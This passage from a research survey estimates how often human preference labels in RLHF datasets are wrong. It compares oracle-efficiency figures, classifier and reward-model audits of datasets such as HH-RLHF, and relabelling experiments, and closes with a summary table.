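| 50% | 64% | 11% | 15% |
| 75% | 57% | 9% | 12% |
| 95% | 25% | 3% | 4% |
| 99% | 7% | 0.6% | 1% |

The calculation assumes that unflipped choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the 2017 oracle was deterministic, even when two clips were close. If people are inconsistent on close clips, that indecision explains part of their shortfall and leaves even less for flips to explain. Another method is to treat every oracle label as a certain answer worth one bit and calculate how much information remains after the flips. By that measure, 40% fewer labels implies a flip rate of 8%, and half efficiency implies 11%. The two methods give the same order of magnitude, and the data can't support a more precise estimate.

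The inputs are also rough, since they come from single runs with human labels and partly reflect the contractors' uneven pace of work. On Ant, people did better than the oracle, which would require a negative flip rate. The efficiency figures evidently reflect both the benefits of human judgment and the harm from human error. If the two cancelled out on a task, the labellers would appear to be perfect.

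Christiano and colleagues allowed for 5% wrong labels, and Ibarz and colleagues estimated 5% to 10%. Both figures are within the limit for Atari. A flip rate of 20%, as in the chatbot retest, would leave at most 36% of the information, so people would need almost three times as many labels as the oracle. The 2017 contractors did better than that on most tasks, perhaps because choosing the better of two short game clips is easier than choosing between two competent answers to a personal question.

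### What a classifier flags

Reward models and classifiers can check far more labels than people can, and their reports contain some of the highest estimates. The program that Pan and colleagues used to flag suspicious labels, an open-source library called Cleanlab, looks for labels at odds with a classifier's predictions. The share it flagged varied widely:

| Dataset | What the labels record | Share flagged |
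|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness of a single response, rated by people | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score of a single response, given by GPT-4 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Human choices between two chatbot responses | 38.97% |
| SHP | Preferences between two Reddit responses | 47.77% |

The two high figures come from the two datasets built from comparisons, and the audit method may explain them. Pan and colleagues treat reward modelling as scoring one response at a time. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, which is about twice its 161,000 training pairs. This suggests that they split each pair into a "good" response and a "bad" one and checked the two separately.

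Splitting pairs this way makes correct choices look wrong. Suppose a faultless annotator picks the better of two randomly drawn responses, and a faultless checker sees one response at a time and calls it good if it is better than the median. In half of the pairs, both responses fall on the same side of the median. The checker then contradicts one of the pair's two labels, because a good response has lost to a better one or a bad response has beaten a worse one. A quarter of all labels therefore look wrong although nobody has made a mistake. This share approaches one half if the two responses in a pair are usually similar in quality. Shen and colleagues found that the paired responses in HH-RLHF are much more similar in content than those in UltraFeedback.

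The estimates of 39% and 48% could therefore arise with few or no human errors. Pan and colleagues didn't test these estimates, since their training experiments used the other three datasets, where they treated the original labels as correct and added artificial flips.

### Eight reward models and three human checkers

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF more carefully, keeping the pairs of responses together. For each pair, they counted how many of eight reward models preferred the response that the original annotator had chosen. All eight models were among the highest scorers on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

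| Models that agreed with the human label | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

The top two rows together give the paper's headline figure, that over 25% of the labels show low or no agreement with the models, but they should be interpreted differently. In one pair where all eight models disagreed with the annotator, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The annotator had preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. In a pair from the second row, the user asked which breed of dog is the smallest. One response said it didn't know and the other asked whether the user had a specific type in mind, so neither was much better than the other.

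If eight models guessed independently on a pair like that, at most three would agree with the annotator 36% of the time, but all eight would disagree only 0.4% of the time. Much of the 18.66% may therefore be pairs that are hard to judge. The 7.11% is too large to come from independent guessing, though the models could share a bias.

Three members of the research group then relabelled 40 pairs from each row. Besides preferring either response, they could answer that both were good or both were bad, and they explained their decisions. Yeh and colleagues used these notes to sort three kinds of problem pair by cause:

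| Cause | All eight models and the checkers contradicted the label | Checkers called both responses bad | Checkers disagreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the original annotator | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
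| Wrong or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only the top row describes slips. The next three describe differences between people, and the last two describe questions where the annotator had to choose even though there was no good answer.

The table allows a rough estimate of the slips. If 64% of the labels that all eight models contradicted are clear mistakes, those mistakes make up 64% × 7.11%, or 4.6%, of the dataset. This overstates the mistakes in that group, because the 64% applies only to pairs where the checkers sided with the models. But the estimate omits mistakes in other groups, and it extrapolates from at most 40 pairs. The 4.6% is far below 25% and close to the 5% to 10% for Atari contractors.

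Yeh and colleagues also cleaned the data according to the cause of the noise. They reversed the labels that all eight reward models contradicted, removed the harmlessness pairs where only one to three models agreed with the label, and kept the rest. GPT-4o judged a language model trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 test prompts. Accuracy on the test set rose from 72% to 83%, but the cleaning had also changed the test labels, so the two figures are not directly comparable. GPT-4o may also favor the same responses as the reward models used in the cleaning, so neither result shows that people would prefer the new model.

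### Reversing a quarter of the labels

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which a language model labels a dataset and people correct only the labels that look doubtful. The test required human labels that they could treat as correct, so they corrected the original labels more boldly, training a reward model on all of them and reversing every label it contradicted. They reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts.

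They then used DPO to train language models on both versions and compared each with the starting model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons on about 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

| Training labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Some reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With this many prompts, the choice of prompts could easily produce a 1-point difference by chance, but it is very unlikely to produce a 4.7-point difference. The gain on HH-RLHF is therefore probably real, at least for this judge and these two trained models, while the gain on TL;DR may not be. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong.

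What that would imply about people can be worked out. Write D for the share of labels that the reward model contradicts and r for the share of pairs on which the reward model is wrong. If its errors are independent of people's, a contradiction means that exactly one of them is wrong:

D = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e), and therefore e = (D − r) / (1 − 2r).

If an audit finds that D is 25%, the annotators could be very careless or perfect, depending on how often the reward model is wrong. The human flip rate is 25% if the reward model is never wrong, 19% if it is wrong on 10% of pairs, 8% if it is wrong on 20%, and zero if it is wrong on 25%.

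Reversing every label that the reward model contradicts replaces people's answers with the model's, so the share of wrong labels changes from e to r. This is an improvement only if r is smaller than e. When D is 25%, that means people were wrong on more than about 15% of pairs. If Xu and colleagues are right, people were wrong on between about 15% and 25% of the pairs in HH-RLHF.

However, a higher win rate doesn't show that the labels became more accurate. Suppose that on every pair 75% of people prefer one response, and everyone labels according to their actual preference. A reward model that learns the majority's preference will contradict 25% of the labels. Reversing those labels corrects no mistakes, but it makes the data unanimous, which widens the reward gaps and strengthens the training signal. A judge who shares the majority's preference will then prefer the resulting model.

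Another result from the same experiments supports this doubt. Xu and colleagues used their finished method to relabel all of HH-RLHF. The reward model that supplied the new labels had matched the supposedly correct labels on only 89.6% of test pairs, yet training on its labels gave a win rate of 58.1%, above the 55.7% from the supposedly correct ones. They attribute this to noise that remained in the human data. The result could equally mean that training on consistent labels produces a model that this judge prefers, whether or not the labels are more accurate.

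The reward model's errors are unlikely to be independent of the annotators' errors, because the model was trained on the same labels it was used to check. If many annotators made the same mistake, the model would have learned it and would not have counted those labels as errors.

### When the person is the authority

Sometimes the annotator is the best authority on which answer is better, as when participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions. When participants rated one answer much better than the other, existing reward models predicted their choice only 58.8% of the time on average, and a language model acting as a judge predicted it 59.6% of the time. An audit using those reward models would have flagged about 41% of the strongest preferences as suspect.

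The retest suggests a flip rate of 15% for such labels. With that rate and a D of 41%, the formula above gives an r of 37%, so most of the contradictions would be the reward models' mistakes. These mistakes were also systematic, with the automatic judges choosing the personalized answer much more often than the users did. Reversing the suspect labels would have trained a chatbot to bring up personal details that people didn't want mentioned.

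Disagreement with a reward model is more useful for deciding which labels to check. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck labels that contradict every model, and assigning more people to pairs on which the models disagree. They also recommend a "both are bad" option, which would keep some arbitrary choices from being recorded as preferences.

### The cases side by side

The table collects the main measurements from all the experiments. Its last column sorts them by the three meanings of noise: slips, disagreement between judges, and a standard that differs from the true reward. Flip rates appear only where one of the formulas above applies.

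| Task | Labellers | Quantity measured | Value | Kind of noise captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers with personal memories, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 crowd workers | Same choice after three days | 68%; flip rate about 20%, or 10% if many mismatches were ties | Slips and unsettled preferences |
| Robot driving past a bystander, de Heuvel and colleagues | 31 people | Same choice in a different view | 67% to 69% | Slips, plus the effect of the display |
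| Language-model responses, Zhang and colleagues | Several annotators per pair | Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% and 24% | Disagreement, with some slips |
| Responses in HelpSteer3, Khorasani and colleagues | Annotators, many with relevant expertise | Match with the other annotators when those were unanimous | 96% to 100% | Slips and disagreement that survived filtering |
| Responses to instructions, Dubois and colleagues | 16 crowd workers | Match with a majority of three | 66%; flip rate about 26% | Slips and disagreement |
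| Simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues | Contractors; a researcher for two tasks | Efficiency compared with an oracle | 50% to 100%; flip rate at most 15% | All three, plus pace of labelling |
| Atari 2017, Christiano and colleagues | Contractors | Efficiency compared with an oracle | Often about 60%; flip rate at most 11% | All three, plus pace of labelling |
| Atari 2018, Ibarz and colleagues | Contractors | Estimated mistake rate | 5% to 10% | Slips, possibly with a different standard |
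| Backflip, Cheng and colleagues | 5 students | Labels that contradict a handwritten reward | Nearly 40% | All three, probably mostly a different standard |
| Standing, walking and running, Metcalf and colleagues | 50 people per pair | Majority labels that differ from the oracle's, first round | 25% to 42% | Different standard and ties; voting removes most slips |
| Car turning left, *Uni-RLHF* | Crowd workers | Match with experts after filtering | 98% | Slips in applying the experts' rules |
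| Robot hand with a pen, Yang and colleagues | Researchers | Labels that contradict the true reward | 55% and 60% | Different standard, or a coding fault |
| Delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | People who knew the true reward | Labels that contradict summed reward | 40% to 51% | Different standard, ties and slips |
| Drone loops, Merk and colleagues | One person | Labels that contradict a handwritten reward | 39% | Different standard and slips |
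| HelpSteer, HH-RLHF and SHP, Pan and colleagues | The datasets' annotators | Labels flagged with the help of a classifier | 3.58%, 38.97% and 47.77% | Slips and disagreement, mixed with the classifier's errors |
| HH-RLHF, Yeh and colleagues | The dataset's annotators | Labels that at most three of eight reward models supported | 25.8%; clear mistakes perhaps 5% | Slips and disagreement, mixed with the models' errors |
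| HH-RLHF and TL;DR, Xu and colleagues | The datasets' annotators | Labels contradicted by a reward model trained on them | 25% and 20% | Slips and disagreement, mixed with the model's errors |
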